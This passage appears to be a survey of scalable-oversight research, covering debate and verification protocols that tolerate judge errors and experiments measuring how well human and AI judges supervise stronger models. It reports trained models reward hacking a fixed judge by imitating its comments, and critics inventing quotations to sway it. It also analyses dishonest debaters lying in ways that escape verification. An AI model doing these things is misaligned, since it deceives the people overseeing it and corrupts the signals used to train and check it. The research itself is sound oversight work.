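Each theorem so far assumes a judge who is always right, and any error it tolerates is a by-product of its proof. Irving (2025), in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, instead seeks a protocol designed to tolerate errors. It is meant for cases where a plan would give safe answers with a perfect judge, or with one who errs only at random, but the real judge makes too many systematic errors for the plan to work. Irving assumes that the judge is wrong on at most a share ε of questions, and that nobody knows which ones. The protocol should be safe whenever this assumption holds.

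### Letting Bob overrule the judge

Irving adds one rule to a debate in which Alice argues that a statement is true and Bob tries to refute her. Bob chooses at most a share ε of all questions, and whenever the debate would put one of them to the judge, Bob gives whatever answer he likes instead.

This power lets an honest debater correct the judge's mistakes. In the caffeine review, a yes needs 50 favourable studies out of 99. Suppose the judge misreads at most eight, so Bob may overwrite eight verdicts. If only 45 studies should count as favourable, the judge's mistakes could raise the total to 53, and Alice's false yes would win. An honest Bob who knows the mistakes can reverse them and bring the total back to 45.

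A dishonest Bob can use the same power to strike out eight good studies, so Alice in effect needs 58 favourable verdicts from the judge instead of 50. If 49 or fewer studies truly count, she can't reach 58, because the judge's mistakes add at most eight. This protects the researcher against false claims. If 66 or more count, she always reaches 58, because the mistakes remove at most eight. If between 50 and 65 count, the result depends on where the mistakes fall, and Alice may lose even though she is right.

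Irving states the general result that, when the debaters have unlimited computing power, Alice can win if and only if she has an argument robust to an ε share of errors. Errors here are differences from the judge's answers. If they are measured against the truth instead, an honest Alice's argument may need to withstand a 2ε share, because it has to survive both the judge's mistakes and Bob's overwriting.

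### A share of which questions?

The assumption is incomplete without a distribution over which to measure the share of errors. One candidate is the natural distribution, such as all the studies in a field. Suppose the judge would misread 1,000 of a million studies, or 0.1%. If those 1,000 all use the same unfamiliar statistical method, debaters can fill a whole review with them, and the judge's error rate on the distribution they induce is then 100%. Irving concludes that a low error rate on the natural distribution is not enough for safety.

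Bob's rule could still stop the false claims here, since an honest Bob could overwrite the verdicts on those 1,000 studies. But a dishonest Bob could overwrite 1,000 verdicts too, and a review has only 99 studies. He could overwrite every verdict in any review, so Alice would never win.

Wei Dai raised this problem in a comment on Irving's post. In his extreme example, the judge is replaced by an oracle that correctly answers whether any given computer program will eventually halt, which no algorithm can determine in general. If the debate is about one program, the relevant answers are a tiny share of the oracle's answers about all programs. Bob can overwrite all the relevant answers, so Alice can win only if she can prove her claim without the oracle. Wei Dai asked whether Bob chooses which answers to overwrite after seeing the question. In the published protocol he does. Irving did not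 address the analogy in his reply.

If Bob had to choose which verdicts to overwrite before seeing the question, the objection would be much weaker. If the million studies were divided into about 10,000 reviews of 99, each with 66 favourable studies, overturning a review would take 17 wrong verdicts. The judge's 1,000 mistakes and Bob's 1,000 overwritten verdicts could then overturn at most 117 reviews, or 1.2% of them. But an honest Bob would need to know the judge's mistakes on every topic in advance.

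Irving also considers measuring the share over the induced distribution. Researchers may not know the natural distribution, but they can always observe the induced one by recording which questions trained debaters bring to the judge. Under this measure, Bob's allowance applies to questions like those in the current debate, as in the example with eight studies out of 99, so Alice has a chance of winning.

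However, the assumption about the judge becomes harder to satisfy. The judge must be right on all but a share ε of the questions the debaters have learnt to ask, and training rewards dishonest debaters for shifting towards questions the judge gets wrong. The judge's accuracy early in training may therefore be a poor guide to its accuracy later.

Wei Dai also asked how an experiment could determine ε, since many of the questions people want to put to judges have no known answers. Irving gave two replies:

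- If larger teams with more expertise and more time give more accurate answers, researchers can compare the ordinary judge with such a team, provided they know the distribution.
- Otherwise, they can raise ε until the system stops making progress on useful work, then lower it a little.

The comparison would not reveal any mistake that the larger team also makes. The second method, which Irving concedes "isn't amazing", finds the largest ε at which honest arguments still win. It does not show whether the judge's actual share of errors is below that ε.

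### A saved copy of Bob

Bob's set is too large to write down, because it has to cover every question the judge might face. Irving solves this by saving a copy of Bob, called Cliff, once the debaters have seen the top-level question. Whenever a question would go to the judge, the protocol asks Cliff whether to overwrite the answer and then resets him, so his choices can't depend on the course of the debate. The verifier also draws questions from the chosen distribution and checks that Cliff doesn't overwrite too many answers, which requires no human answers.

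But Cliff must have a view on every question before the debate has shown which ones matter. Irving suggests building him up step by step as the debate moves down a branch, but does not know how. Different branches can lead to the same question, so the protocol can't simply give each branch its own part of the allowance. Real debaters could also use only sets they can describe efficiently, and the result for unlimited computing power does not cover that case.

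### Spot checks with a single AI system

Irving's rule protects the researcher only if Bob is honest and knows where the judge errs. *How to Avoid Debate*, by Chen, Kalai and Xi, describes protocols without Bob. One AI system carries out the whole plan and records each question with its answer. The verifier then picks some entries at random and asks the judge those questions.

This works for robust plans, whose result stays the same if up to a share ε of the answers change. Suppose 66 of the 99 caffeine studies are favourable and the AI system falsely reports that there is no majority. Its record must contain at least 17 false verdicts. Checking a random verdict finds a false one about one time in six, so 25 checks have a 99% chance of finding at least one. In general, a false result requires more than a share ε of false entries, so the number of checks grows with 1/ε and does not depend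 on the length of the plan.

The AI system could also cheat by recording answers that don't lead to the result it reports, or by changing its record once it knows which entries the verifier wants to see. To prevent this, the protocol requires the system to first send a short cryptographic fingerprint that fixes the whole record. The system must then use a standard method to prove that a record with this fingerprint leads to the reported result. This proof doesn't involve the judge, because once the answers are recorded, the rest is ordinary computation.

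Chen, Kalai and Xi also give a version that is secure without cryptography, even against a system with unlimited computing power. This version has more trouble when later questions depend on earlier answers, because a system that can slightly adjust its early answers can also influence which questions come later. So the system must send a checksum for each round of questions at the start, which leaves it only one version of each round that is close to the truth. With d rounds, the verifier needs roughly d/ε checks.

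The paper assumes the oracle's answers are correct, but its argument extends to a judge who errs. Suppose the judge misreads eight of the 99 studies. In the worst case, all eight are among the 17 false verdicts, but the judge still recognises the other nine as false, so the verifier only has to make more checks.

| Studies the judge misreads | False verdicts the judge still recognises | Random checks to expose the lie with 99% probability |
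|---|---|---|
| 0 | 17 | 25 |
| 4 | 13 | 33 |
| 8 | 9 | 49 |
| 12 | 5 | 89 |

This comes close to what Irving asked for. The errors may be systematic, or even placed by an adversary, because the verifier picks the entries at random and nobody can influence the choice. The share of errors is measured over the questions in this one plan, so the natural distribution doesn't matter. An average error rate also limits how many results can be overturned. If the judge misreads 1% of the studies across many such reviews, at most 5.8% of the reviews can contain the 17 misread studies needed to overturn the result.

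However, an honest AI system must record what the judge would say. If it recorded the truth about all 99 studies, 49 checks would have a 98% chance of including at least one of the eight that the judge misreads, and the verifier would then reject a correct result. Predicting the judge's answers does no harm here, because up to 16 mistakes leave the majority unchanged.

The share of errors a protocol can survive falls quickly with depth. In the review with three levels of twelve subclaims, where eight of the twelve hold wherever a claim is true, eight wrong details out of 1,728 can overturn the result. The review therefore withstands an error share of about one in 250. With five levels, the limit is about one in 8,000.

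Exposing a false "no" in the three-level review takes about 1,000 random checks, compared with 293 debates under the weighted picks of Li and colleagues. The single AI system also has to answer all 1,728 leaf questions, so this approach can't handle arguments too long to write out.

### Keeping the checks secret

Random checks are useful only if the AI system can't tell which entries the verifier will pick. Guan, Kalai and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding*, ensure this by saving the system's state when its record is complete. The verifier restores that state before each question about the record, so no answer can depend on the other questions. Their protocol needs about 1/ε human answers. It uses no cryptography, which they consider an advantage because AI is increasing scrutiny of the unproven assumptions behind cryptography. The protocol fails if the system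 can keep notes somewhere that the verifier doesn't restore.

A test of the protocol used the same kind of six-pixel classifier that served as the judge in the 2018 digit experiment. The classifier voted on many random six-pixel views of one image, from 256 up to 67 million, to determine whether most votes went to a given digit. For a typical image, about 30% of the votes could change without changing the result. The verifier therefore needed to check only 74 to 80 votes, even out of 67 million, to keep the chance of accepting a false result below one in a trillion.

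A judge who is wrong on 40% of random views can still support a reliable plan. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because Guan and colleagues used only images on which the plan was right and fairly robust, and nobody chose the views to mislead the classifier. They also note that a verifier could have estimated such a majority alone by sampling about as many views.

Goldwasser and Kalai (2026), in *Incrementally Verifiable Oracle Aided Computation*, remove the conversation. The AI system attaches a short proof to its result, and the verifier uses a secret key to determine which answers to check. They prove that such a proof can't be sound if anyone can verify it by a fixed public procedure with little published data and few oracle queries, even for a plan that only takes a majority. A liar who can work out which answers the procedure will check can put the false ones elsewhere.

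Their alternative is an oracle that digitally signs each answer. Anyone can then verify the result without asking the oracle again, and the plan doesn't have to be robust. But a signature shows only that the judge gave an answer, so a single wrong answer can still make the result wrong. The judge would also have to answer every question in the plan at least once, so the method suits databases better than people with little time.

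### Correcting an oracle with algebra

For some functions, you can turn an oracle that is right on average into one that is almost certainly right on every question. Suppose a calculator is meant to multiply any whole number from 0 to 100 by a fixed secret number and give the remainder after division by 101. It gives the right answer for every number except 37. Asking about 37 repeatedly would give the same wrong answer each time.

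Instead, we can pick a random number r from 0 to 100 and ask about r and 37 + r, subtracting 101 if the sum is above 100. If both answers are correct, subtracting the first from the second, again as a remainder, gives the correct answer for 37. Each of the two inputs is equally likely to be any of the 101 numbers, so the chance that either is 37 is about 2%. Repeating this with new values of r and taking the most common result makes an error extremely unlikely.

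Computer scientists call this random self-reduction, because it reduces a particular question to random questions about the same function. It also works for polynomials of degree k, using k + 1 random questions. It would be an ideal remedy for a judge's systematic errors, since the judge would only have to be right on most questions from a known distribution.

Chen, Kalai and Xi rely on the same kind of structure in their second main result. If the oracle is a polynomial of low degree, the verifier needs only one answer from it, and the plan doesn't have to be robust:

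1. The AI system encodes all the questions in the plan as one polynomial G, and the answers as another polynomial F. If the answers are correct, F(z) = O(G(z)) at every point z.
2. It commits to both polynomials and proves that the answers in F lead to the reported result.
3. The verifier picks a random point u and asks the oracle whether F(u) = O(G(u)).

If any recorded answer is false, F and O(G) are different polynomials. Two different polynomials of low degree agree at very few points, so comparing them at a random u almost always reveals that an answer is false.

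Human judgment is not known to have this structure. Suppose there are two studies, numbered 0 and 1, with verdicts O(0) and O(1). The simplest polynomial that gives both verdicts is (1 − z) × O(0) + z × O(1). At z = 5 its value is −4 × O(0) + 5 × O(1). There is no study 5 for the judge to read, so someone would have to read both studies to calculate this value. With a million studies, the value at a typical point depends on all million verdicts. A computer can calculate it for a public database, but with human judgment someone would have to judge every study, which is the work the protocol was supposed to save.

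Random self-reduction has the same problem. Nobody knows how to answer "Was this trial randomised incorrectly?" by combining the answers to questions about randomly chosen other trials.

A result relativizes if it holds for every possible oracle. According to Guan and colleagues, UK AISI considers this property necessary for an interactive proof to be relevant to AI safety. The 2018 debate theorem relativizes, unlike the classical theorem that a single prover can convince a verifier of any true PSPACE statement.

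*How to Avoid Debate* describes a 2025 proof by Barbara, Chiesa and Guan that no efficient single-prover method can work for every plan and every oracle, since one wrong answer can change the result. A single-prover protocol therefore needs an extra assumption about the plan or the judge. Such an assumption can also help debate, since Li and colleagues show their protocol is the best possible only if nothing more is known about the structure of human judgments. Chen, Kalai and Xi suggest studying oracles that a simple machine learning model could learn, which would be a weaker requirement than being a polynomial.

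### Human error as a term in the proof

In the protocols above, a judge's systematic mistakes are tied to particular questions. Zhang and colleagues instead model mistakes a person makes while carrying out a check. Their proof sets separate limits on three kinds of failure: the AI system may answer inadequately, the person may carry out the check incorrectly, and a correctly performed check may fail to expose a false claim.

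The person keeps a running score that starts at 1. Each passed check multiplies the score by 1/(1 − c(1 − q)), where c is the smallest chance of performing a check correctly and q is the largest chance that a correctly performed check passes a false claim. The person accepts the claim when the score reaches, for example, 20, and rejects it at the first failed check. The person then accepts a false claim at most one time in 20, even if the AI system adapts its answers along the way.

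A conference schedule with 100 requirements shows how demanding this can be. If the schedule has one conflict, a random check finds it 1% of the time. With c at 90%, each passed check raises the score by 0.9%, so reaching 20 takes 332 checks. A correct schedule has to pass all of them, and the guaranteed chance of that is practically zero. To guarantee a 90% chance, the person could make a mistake on only about one check in 2,800, even if the AI system always answered adequately. A single conflict makes the schedule wrong, so the problem has no robustness to make checking easier.

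Better checks can help more than additional ones. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a person verifying the product of two matrices. Multiplying them again would expose any error, but a person who does this correctly only 93.8% of the time may accept a false product 6.2% of the time. With the same total effort, the person could instead run five small random tests, each of which, when done correctly, exposes a false product at least half the time. If each test is done correctly 99.1% of the time, the chance of accepting a false product is at most 3.3%. Both reliability figures are assumed, and nobody has measured them in people.

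Measuring them would be difficult because, as Zhang and colleagues note, a success rate averaged over people, rounds or tasks is no evidence for a worst-case limit such as c. In a comment on Irving's post, Roger Dearnaley listed reasons such averages can mislead. People make more mistakes when they are tired, rushed or stressed, and those mistakes are mostly random, but a manipulated person may err in a direction the manipulator can predict.

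### When errors come together

If a plan is not robust, Chen, Kalai and Xi suggest adding redundancy, by rephrasing each question or by asking several people and taking the majority answer. The 2025 version of prover-estimator debate used a similar method to make arguments stable, in which Alice supports each subclaim with many pieces of evidence and the majority decides. Errors shrink rapidly only if the pieces fail independently, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues said the protocol cannot verify this independence by asking the oracle.

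A blog post, *Correlated evidence can quietly break debate’s stability construction*, works out what happens when pieces of evidence aren't independent. Suppose each piece has a 10% chance of being misleading. If 101 pieces are independent, there is practically no chance that most of them mislead. But if they all rely on the same source, and that source is wrong 10% of the time, then the majority is wrong 10% of the time, however many pieces Alice adds. Testing the pieces one by one wouldn't reveal the difference, because each is misleading 10% of the time in both cases.

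If the errors of any two pieces have even a weak correlation of 1%, a billion pieces count as no more than 100 independent ones by the post's measure. Under the post's worst-case bound, the majority could then be wrong up to about 0.6% of the time, or about 5% if the correlation is 10%.

A flaw that affects only part of the evidence can do more damage than one that affects every piece, which the post describes as the extreme case. If the flaw affects a different 51 of the 101 pieces each time, it can occur nearly 20% of the time while each piece misleads only 10% of the time.

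The corrected definition of stability from July 2026 limits only the error in Bob's overall probability for each subclaim, so it no longer relies on independent errors. If all 101 subclaims are true and each of his probabilities is off by at most e, his probability for the majority is off by at most 1.98e. This bound holds even when errors are correlated, and the flaw that affects 51 subclaims at a time reaches it exactly.

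However, the correction removes the benefit of redundancy. When all the pieces are true, ρ is 1 for a single piece of evidence, 1.5 for a majority of three and 1.98 for a majority of 101. By this measure, more evidence makes an argument slightly less stable. The definition also doesn't help when the evidence itself is flawed. If all the studies use the same faulty dataset, the majority will be wrong even if the judge reads every study correctly.

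Correlation between the judge's own errors matters just as much. The table shows its effect in the three-level review whose correct answer is yes, when the judge is wrong on 1% of the leaf questions that the weighted picks select.

| How the judge's errors fall | Reviews with a wrong result |
|---|---|
| Independently on each detail | about 1 in a million |
| On every detail of a review at once | 1% |
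| On eight details at once, in the worst places | 64% |

A judge who fails completely on a few reviews therefore does much less damage than one with the same average error rate who makes a few badly placed mistakes in many reviews.

As a partial defence, the post proposes estimating the correlation from past debates with the same AI system and ignoring a majority when the worst-case bound is too high. This would require a long record of debates in which someone later found out the truth, and Alice could behave honestly until a debate that mattered.

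## What have experiments with judges measured so far?

The error limits for each protocol apply to the judge's answers to leaf questions, but experiments have rarely measured how often those answers are wrong. Most studies test how a protocol affects the judge's overall accuracy, according to *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Protocols* (2025). The judge reads an entire debate and picks an answer, and the researchers count how often it is right.

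In a progress update in late 2023, researchers at the AI company Anthropic explained why their judges read one continuous transcript, with no tree of subclaims, and did not have to concentrate on a single disputed point. They thought this would make debates less brittle, and accepted that some questions would take a great deal of effort to settle this way and others might be impossible.

### Debate against a single adviser

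Early experiments used QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about long stories. The debaters knew the story, and the judge saw only the passages they quoted. Researchers compared debate with consultancy, in which one adviser argues for an assigned answer that is wrong half the time. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael et al., 2023) found that judges were more accurate under debate. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan et al., 2024) found the same for human and AI judges when the debaters were language models. Kenton and colleagues (2024) tested weak AI judges who could see everything the debaters saw, and found that debate did not reliably make these judges more accurate than answering alone.

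Consultancy of this kind is easy to beat, because a judge who always believes the adviser will be right only half the time. Julian Michael said in a talk, *Empirical Progress on Debate*, that the AI judge in one early experiment believed the adviser about 90% of the time. He and his colleagues then trained a better-calibrated judge, who again could not see the story, for *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024). Debate was the only method they tested in which stronger debaters made the judge significantly more accurate.

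Open consultancy is a harder test, because the adviser argues for its own answer. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) used it as the baseline for debate, on 976 programming problems and 120 abstract puzzles from the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark. A strong model proposed a solution and defended it, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was right. The debates added a critic, a second copy of the strong model, which said whether it agreed and why before the judge decided. The score, macro-F1, gives equal weight to right and wrong solutions, so a judge can't do well by approving everything.

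| Debaters | Judge | Tasks | Gain of debate over open consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | 7 to 14 points, depending on the prompt |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 14 points |
| Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 16 points |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Programming | No significant change |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Programming | No significant change |

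In the first three pairings, the share of wrong solutions that the judge approved fell by 7 to 10 percentage points. This matters for training because approving a wrong solution rewards bad work.

Debate helped only where the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones. In those pairings, the judge's score ended within three points of the critic's. In the other two pairings, the critic had no useful lead, and the judges checked less once it joined. When gpt-oss-20B reached a correct verdict, it had worked through the problem itself 82% of the time under open consultancy, but 31% of the time with a critic in the debate.

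These scores therefore reflect the critic as much as the judge. Removing all the rebuttals also left at least 94% of the verdicts unchanged in the three successful pairings. A single critique was nearly always enough to produce the same verdict, so the experiment is a weak test of the long exchanges that the theorems rely on.

### When the experts disagree

Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, found a setting in which debate did worse than independent advice. They took 620 expert-level multiple-choice questions on which two strong models gave different answers and one of them was right. Weak AI judges then chose an answer in one of four ways:

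| What the judge received | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No help | 19.6% |
| A debate in which neither expert could change its answer | 49.2% |
| Independent arguments from the two experts | 57.0% |
| A discussion in which the experts looked for the point they disagreed on and could change their minds | 62.1% |

A judge who picked one of the experts' two answers at random would have been right half the time, so these judges got almost nothing from the debate beyond the answers themselves. With the GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 pair, stronger judges did about three points better with debate than with the discussion.

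The 62.1% score is weak evidence about the judges, because the experts ended their discussions in agreement at least 96% of the time and the judge accepted the agreed answer in 605 of 607 cases. A judge who knew which expert was generally better and always sided with that expert would have scored 64.6%. On the hardest benchmark, judges reached the right answer only 38% of the time after discussions between GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, compared with 57% after independent advice, because the experts often agreed on the wrong answer.

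Jiang and colleagues assume that the experts follow instructions and generally reason reliably. The debate theorems are about a debater who may lie, so the comparison does not test the theorems.

### People as judges

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, published by Carro, Mester and colleagues in October 2026, reports results from 507 human participants. The researchers wrote 100 pairs of claims, each with one true and one false, about scientific and technical developments that few people know well. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 defended one claim each, in three turns of at most 100 words. About half the participants started with a mistaken general belief about the topic.

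The share of participants who picked the true claim rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it. With a single adviser on an assigned side, the share fell from 51.3% to 48.8%. The rise under debate is statistically significant, but debate's advantage over the single adviser is less certain. The percentages imply groups of 92 and 80 people, so the nine-point gap between the final scores has a margin of error of about 15 points. The debate group also started well below one half, so it had more room to improve.

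Participants' confidence weakly predicted whether they were right. Among all those who judged a debate alone or before a group discussion, 61% were right, rising to 75% among those who rated their confidence at 85 or more out of 100. When the researchers combined several people's answers in a vote weighted by confidence, the groups were right 45.8% of the time before the debate and 65.3% after it. Discussing the debate in a group afterwards did not improve accuracy.

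The AI judges in the study gained less. Without any induced beliefs, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 went from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that could be due to chance. Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. For Claude Sonnet 4, debate was no better than a single adviser. Panels of seven AI judges were no more accurate than panels of three.

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, tested people against open consultancy. In a preliminary experiment, all 192 participants could question an AI system, and half also read short AI-written arguments for both answers. Those who read the arguments got 73% right, and the others got 69%. The AI system alone scored 75%.

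Their main experiment shows how an adviser can bias a judge, though it involved no debate. 106 freelancers answered 48 questions about law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. They saw GPT-4's answer, knowing that it was usually right, and then researched each question online for about 20 minutes. Half of them also received research suggestions from GPT-4. That group got 73% right, and the other group got 74%. Accepting all of GPT-4's answers would have given 75%.

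On the questions GPT-4 got wrong, participants became more confident in its answer after doing their own research. Many took the lack of contrary evidence as confirmation. This error was systematic, and extra time made it worse. Because it appeared when GPT-4 was wrong, an average over questions GPT-4 mostly gets right makes participants look better at finding errors than they are.

The same problem affects an influential 2022 experiment, in which people working with an AI system did better than either alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the conversations and suggest that many participants answered the questions they knew and accepted the AI system's answers to the rest. This can raise average accuracy even if no one notices the AI system's mistakes. In the longer version of their paper, *Confirmation bias* (2025), they also note that the judges in Khan and colleagues' study agreed more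 often with stronger advisers and became less accurate as a result.

Recchia and colleagues knew of no public test in which human judges did better with an oversight protocol than with open consultancy from a frontier model. The study by Carro and colleagues is not such a test, because its adviser was assigned the claims it argued for.

### Debaters who learn what the judge accepts

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained the debaters to persuade the judge, which the 2026 experiments described so far did not do. They trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition-style mathematics problems, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as a judge that stayed the same throughout. They trained on the judge's rewards and used the correct answers only to measure the results.

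When the model only submitted solutions, it learnt to write comments that looked like the judge's own. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained them. The correlation between the judge's verdicts and the truth fell steadily, and the model's accuracy eventually fell too, while its rewards kept rising.

Adding a critic, trained at the same time, kept the judge's verdicts reliable for much longer. The model's accuracy peaked at 74.7% with the critic, 72.6% without it, and 77.3% when the correct answers determined the rewards. Keeping accuracy near its peak was a greater benefit than the small gain in the peak itself, because without known answers nobody can tell when to stop training.

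The critic also learnt to exploit the judge. In early runs it wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every debate, until the researchers penalised critiques above a word limit (they tested limits of up to 150 words). They expect debate training to end with the players exploiting the judge unless something restrains them. When they weakened the judge by making it answer briefly without reasoning first, the critic invented quotations from the solution and easily swayed the judge. Letting the first debater reply made the weakened judge more reliable.

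The judge voted eight times on each debate and the researchers averaged the votes, which reduces random error. The decline without a critic was therefore mostly systematic. The judge and the set of problems stayed fixed, and only the solutions changed. A judge's accuracy measured on untrained debaters may not last once the debaters train against that judge.

Guan and Hou also trained debaters, in a test of prover-estimator debate where, unusually, the judge answered leaf questions. The debaters were Llama models with one to eight billion parameters, working on QuALITY questions. Larger models, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, judged the leaf claims by majority vote over several checks. The estimator's accuracy did not clearly improve from around 60%, and the prover's average reward stayed near or below zero. The prover's subclaims often had little to do with the claim above them, and the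 rewards were only weakly related to correctness.

Guan and Hou used the judge's verdicts as the correct answers when they scored the estimator, so their data can't be used to measure how often the judge was wrong. In the theorems, too, the judge O defines the correct answer. Guan and Hou attribute the failure to a mismatch between the protocol's incentives and what models can learn through training. But the experiment used small models and shallow debates, and the subclaims were incoherent, so it doesn't establish whether the protocol would fail under better conditions.

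### Why whole-debate accuracy is not a leaf error rate

The studies differ in what they sampled and in what the judge had to decide:

| Study | Source of the questions | Who chose the arguments | What the judge decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elasky and colleagues | Programming and puzzle benchmarks | AI models, free to agree or disagree | Whether a solution is right, after a whole debate |
| Jiang and colleagues | Benchmark questions that divided two experts | AI models, each defending its own answer | The answer, after a whole debate |
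| Carro and colleagues | Claims written for the study | AI models on assigned sides | Which claim is true, after a whole debate |
| Recchia and colleagues, main study | Specialist questions, new or adapted | An AI adviser, plus the participants' own research | The answer, without a debate |
| Kenton and colleagues | Mathematics problems | AI models trained against the judge | Whether the final answer is right, after a whole debate |
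| Guan and Hou | Questions about long stories | AI models in training | Single leaf claims |

An accuracy figure for whole debates combines several things. Suppose a share u of debates come down to one decisive leaf question, and the judge gets that question wrong with probability δ. In the remaining debates, the judge picks the right answer with probability g. Then

accuracy = u × (1 − δ) + (1 − u) × g.

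If an experiment reports an accuracy of 90%, δ could take very different values:

- If every debate reaches a decisive leaf question, δ is 10%.
- If 80% of debates do and the judge guesses in the rest, δ is zero.
- If half of them do and the judge already knows the answer in the other half, δ is 20%.

The formula is a simplification, because a judge who reads a whole transcript may weigh many points at once or be swayed by a debater's tone. Kenton and colleagues note that their judge had to rule on the final answer, so after finding a flaw in the reasoning it might still have to solve the problem itself. That is much harder than recognising one faulty step, which is all a leaf question requires.

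Even a perfect judge can have low accuracy on single debates. In the three-level example under the protocol of Li and colleagues, an honest Alice always wins, but a careful liar loses only one debate in 64. If Alice lies this way in half the debates, a perfect judge names the right winner 50.8% of the time. In the 2018 digit game, by contrast, a classifier that was often wrong on random views decided 89% of debates correctly.

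A leaf error rate measured on benchmark questions would not show whether a judge meets the theorems' limits either. The limit for doubly-efficient debate is on the judge's largest bias, which an average can hide. The limits for prover-estimator debate and the protocol of Li and colleagues apply to the leaf questions that particular debaters bring to the judge. Carro and colleagues say their results concern average cases, because their debaters defended assigned claims and could not look for claims on which people are easily misled.

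The experiments are also too small to detect the error rates that matter. If a judge made no mistakes on 976 independent problems, its true error rate could still be about 0.3%. That is thirty times the 1 in 10,000 that prover-estimator debate allowed in the three-level example. Mistakes in the benchmarks make small error rates even harder to measure. In a companion post, *When does debate help a weak judge?*, Elasky and colleagues report that machine-generated labels were often wrong, which led them to abandon several datasets.

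### Verdicts on single steps

A few studies come closer to testing judges on leaf questions. Zhang and colleagues describe a 2020 experiment by Saunders and colleagues in which each person saw only one step of an argument. The participants could flag some invalid arguments, but their judgments of individual steps varied widely and the combined verdict was unreliable. So even small pieces of an argument may be too hard for people to judge well.

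AI judges also make many mistakes on single steps. *Reasoning Jury* (2026) compared models' verdicts on individual reasoning steps with human labels. GPT-5.4 had a balanced accuracy of 83.9%, or an average error rate of about 16% when sound and flawed steps count equally. The protocol of Li and colleagues tolerates an error rate of less than 2% in the three-level example. The two figures are not directly comparable, because a debater can break a difficult step down further before it reaches the judge.

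Asking an AI judge the same question repeatedly may not help much. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) reports how strongly errors correlate when several copies of one model vote on the same item. On one benchmark the correlation was 0.94 to 0.97 for Qwen3 models and 0.66 to 0.71 for MiniMax models, so most of these judges' errors are systematic. By the measure used earlier for correlated evidence, any number of votes counts as at most about 1.1 independent votes for Qwen3 and 1.5 for MiniMax. Juries that mixed model families also did worse than they would have with independent errors.

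## Which of these assumptions could an experiment test?

Irving wants assumptions about human judges that are sensible in advance, that experiments can verify and that lead to good protocols. The assumptions behind the debate theorems differ a great deal in how well experiments can verify them. Testing a judge on a sample of questions can put an upper limit on the average error rate, but it can only find counterexamples to a claim about every question a debater could ask.

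| Assumption | What a study would sample | Where the right answers come from | What a clean result establishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| The judge is right on every question | Leaf questions, including misleading ones | Experts or computation | Nothing beyond the tested questions |
| The judge's bias is below a limit on every question | Many judges on each of many questions | Experts, or a very large panel | A limit for the tested questions |
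| Low leaf error rate on the induced distribution | Leaf questions from trained debaters | Experts with more time | An upper limit for those debaters |
| Low error rate on the natural distribution | Questions people ordinarily ask | Cases where the answer later came out | An upper limit for ordinary questions |
| Stable decompositions | Decompositions that debaters write | Calculation, plus the true sub-answers | An upper limit on the share of unstable ones |
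| A small Lipschitz constant K | Runs of a plan with altered answers | Not needed | Only a lower limit on K |

### Thirty thousand judgments without a mistake

Suppose a judge answers n independent questions and makes no mistakes. If the true error rate is δ, the chance of this is (1 − δ)^n, which falls below 5% once δ exceeds about 3/n. A researcher can then say with 95% confidence that the error rate is at most 3/n.

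In the three-level caffeine review, prover-estimator debate could tolerate a leaf error rate of about 0.01%. Showing that a judge meets this limit takes about 30,000 judgments without a mistake. At five minutes each, that is more than a year of full-time work for one person. One mistake raises the required number to about 47,000, and two raise it to about 63,000. A judge who is good enough will often fail the test. For example, a judge with a true error rate of 0.005%, half the limit, has only a 22% chance of getting all 30,000 right.

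Refuting the assumption takes far fewer questions than confirming it. A judge with an error rate of 0.01% has a 3% chance of making at least one mistake in 300 questions, so a single mistake is evidence that the rate is higher. A judge who errs 1% of the time has a 95% chance of making at least one mistake in 300 questions. A first experiment should be small, since most judges will probably fail it.

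The formula requires independent questions. Suppose researchers take 300 leaf questions from each of 100 literature reviews, and the judge answers all 30,000 correctly. If the judge tends to misunderstand whole topics, the effective sample size is closer to 100 than to 30,000, and the judge could still fail on 3% of reviews. Taking one leaf question from each of 30,000 debates avoids this problem but requires running all those debates.

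Repeating a question measures only a judge's random error, so an experiment also needs new questions. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), a single AI judge's repeated verdicts agreed about 86% of the time, compared with about 76% for verdicts from different judges. A bias such as favouring whichever answer comes first can still decide a majority vote after many repetitions.

### Claims about every question

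An experiment can test a judge on every logic-gate question in cross-examination, because a gate with two inputs and one output has only eight cases. It can't test every plain-language leaf question, because Alice can always write a new one. One confirmed mistake refutes the assumption that the judge is always right, but no number of correct answers to leaf questions can prove it.

Testing the uniform limit in doubly-efficient debate, a bias below 0.1/K on every question, takes many judges per question as well as many questions. For a plan with K = 1, the limit is ten percentage points. If 29 randomly chosen judges all correctly answer a question that has a definite answer, a researcher can be 95% confident that the bias on that question is below the limit. With K = 10, this takes 299 judges. Where careful experts disagree, the correct answer is itself a probability, and estimating it to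 within five percentage points takes nearly 400 experts.

All this covers only one question. Even if 30 judges answered each of 300 questions without a mistake, about 1% of questions could still exceed the ten-point limit, and the theorem requires that none do.

*Stability vs. Manipulability* (2026) reports that AI judges gave stable verdicts when a question was repeated or they were prompted again neutrally, but that a challenge in conversation could reverse those verdicts. If people behave similarly, a test with neutral wording will understate the bias a debater can produce.

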